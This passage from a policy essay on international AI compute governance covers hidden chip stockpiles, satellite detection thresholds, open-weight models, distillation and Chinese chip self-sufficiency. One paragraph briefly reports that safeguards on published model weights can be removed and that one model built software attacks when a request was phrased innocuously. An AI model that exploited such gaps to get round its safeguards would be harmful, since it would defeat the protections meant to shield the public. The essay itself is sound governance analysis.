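Parties could lengthen those periods by slowing the fall in computing requirements. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that leads towards superintelligence, partly because better methods would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the training limit. The restrictions would not bind a state outside the agreement, but that state would stop receiving new ideas from the world's leading laboratories. If this reduced *g* from 3 to 1.5, a state with a hundredth of the computing power it needed would have to wait 11 years instead of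 four. However, research is much harder to monitor than chip shipments, and methods already published would remain available.

### Why hidden chips become the weak point

Falling requirements also affect how well an agreement can enforce its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for the size of training run or data centre at which a policy stops working. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first.

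New chips are easier to control because inspectors can track each one from the factory, however many a prohibited run needs. As requirements fall, a state might eventually build a secret fab for simpler chips, but the fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Investigators must search the world for existing chips. Epoch AI's public data covered 20.2 million AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. Researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. China had another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. But researchers had located the data centres of only 15% of the total. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

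Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one small test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A government could do better, but the program missed the smaller sites because their cooling equipment doesn't stand out. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

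The next table assumes that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s today, and shows when smaller sites would become sufficient.

| H100-equivalents needed | Power | What the site looks like | If *g* is 3 | If *g* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large data centre | Now | Now |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling towers or chillers | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary rooftop chillers | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
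| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |

On these assumptions, satellites would become unreliable after about two years at the usual estimate of *g*, even though new chips would still be easy to track. A state that hid its chips could gain more time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

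Hidden chips would be especially hard to find in a state outside the agreement, because flights over its territory and checks of its electricity records would normally need its cooperation. Controlling supply early is therefore more useful than controlling it late, because it keeps the hidden stock small.

*The Closing Window* describes a possible endpoint in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments can no longer control AI through computing power at all. Belfield likewise accepts that large improvements in methods would weaken the case for a Secure Chips Agreement.

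### What withholding chips does not prevent

A state that cannot train an advanced model may be able to download the weights of a published one. Since January 2026, the best published models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

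Safeguards give little protection once a model's weights are public. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build working attacks on software when the task did not sound malicious. CAISI also notes that people who run a published model themselves can remove its safeguards.

The owner can also train the model further. The MIRI draft would cap this training at 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could do in 12 days on the draft's assumptions. An agreement that included China could stop many of the leading publishers from releasing stronger models, but it could not recall the copies people already have. If China stayed outside, its firms could keep publishing new models.

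Distillation is another way around a shortage of chips. A developer sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Osmonbekov reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at some tasks than at others.

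Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because the student model needs only the teacher model's answers. American firms are now trying to block it, and the CNBC report that Tao cites predicts that these efforts, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, will widen China's lag. If the firms succeed, the lag will more clearly reflect the effect of the chip shortage. Distillation usually helps a follower approach the model it copies but not overtake it. If an agreement stopped the leaders from advancing, though, non-parties could nearly catch up this way, so parties would have good reason to restrict non-parties' use of their best models online.

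Many uses of AI also need only modest computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls built around chips are out of date because developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less computing power. It proposes adding limits on large training runs, on what people may ask powerful models to do, and on who may use them through the cloud.

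This argument is incomplete as a claim about who leads, because DeepSeek's rivals can use its efficient methods too and have more chips to use them on. It is much more convincing about a fixed level of capability, since every improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to reach that level.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that controls on chips, like those on chipmaking machines, will shorten the suppliers' monopoly by sending customers to Chinese rivals. Testing this claim requires asking what China would have done without the controls.

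China would certainly have tried to build a chip industry even without the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the next year, aimed to replace many imported components. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production was under way for years before the present AI boom. A second national fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. This rise does not show how much the October 2022 controls added, because the funds were already growing and American sanctions on the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei had begun before the second fund.

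The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the government's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is weaker. But they will accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when Western ones are hard to get. Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. After Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, one Chinese analyst told Tao that a long halt could speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Without controls, more of these companies would have stayed with Nvidia, and Huawei would have had fewer customers finding faults in its software.

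IFP, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei already can't meet demand because foreign controls on chipmaking machines limit its production, so extra customers would not let it make many more chips. IFP adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips whenever it likes by restricting foreign ones. Events in 2026 support both points. Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips, and China held back most of the H200s that the US government had approved.

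Without controls, China would probably be less self-sufficient in chips but own far more of them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that buying three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies had made 900,000 H100-equivalents so far. Even if the controls caused all of that production, it would replace less than a third of such a purchase.

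Withholding chips almost certainly leaves China with less computing power for the next few years, even after counting the extra chips it makes in response. But if the controls also lead China to stop needing foreign suppliers sooner, those suppliers will lose influence while a long agreement still depends on it. Withholding chipmaking machines delays China's independence from those suppliers, so the overall effect depends on the mix of controls. No evidence yet shows which effect is larger.

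As with chipmaking machines, this objection applies mainly to an agreement that leaves China out. Relaxing the controls would not undo their effect on China's plans, because Chinese officials and companies would expect the United States to cut off supplies again.
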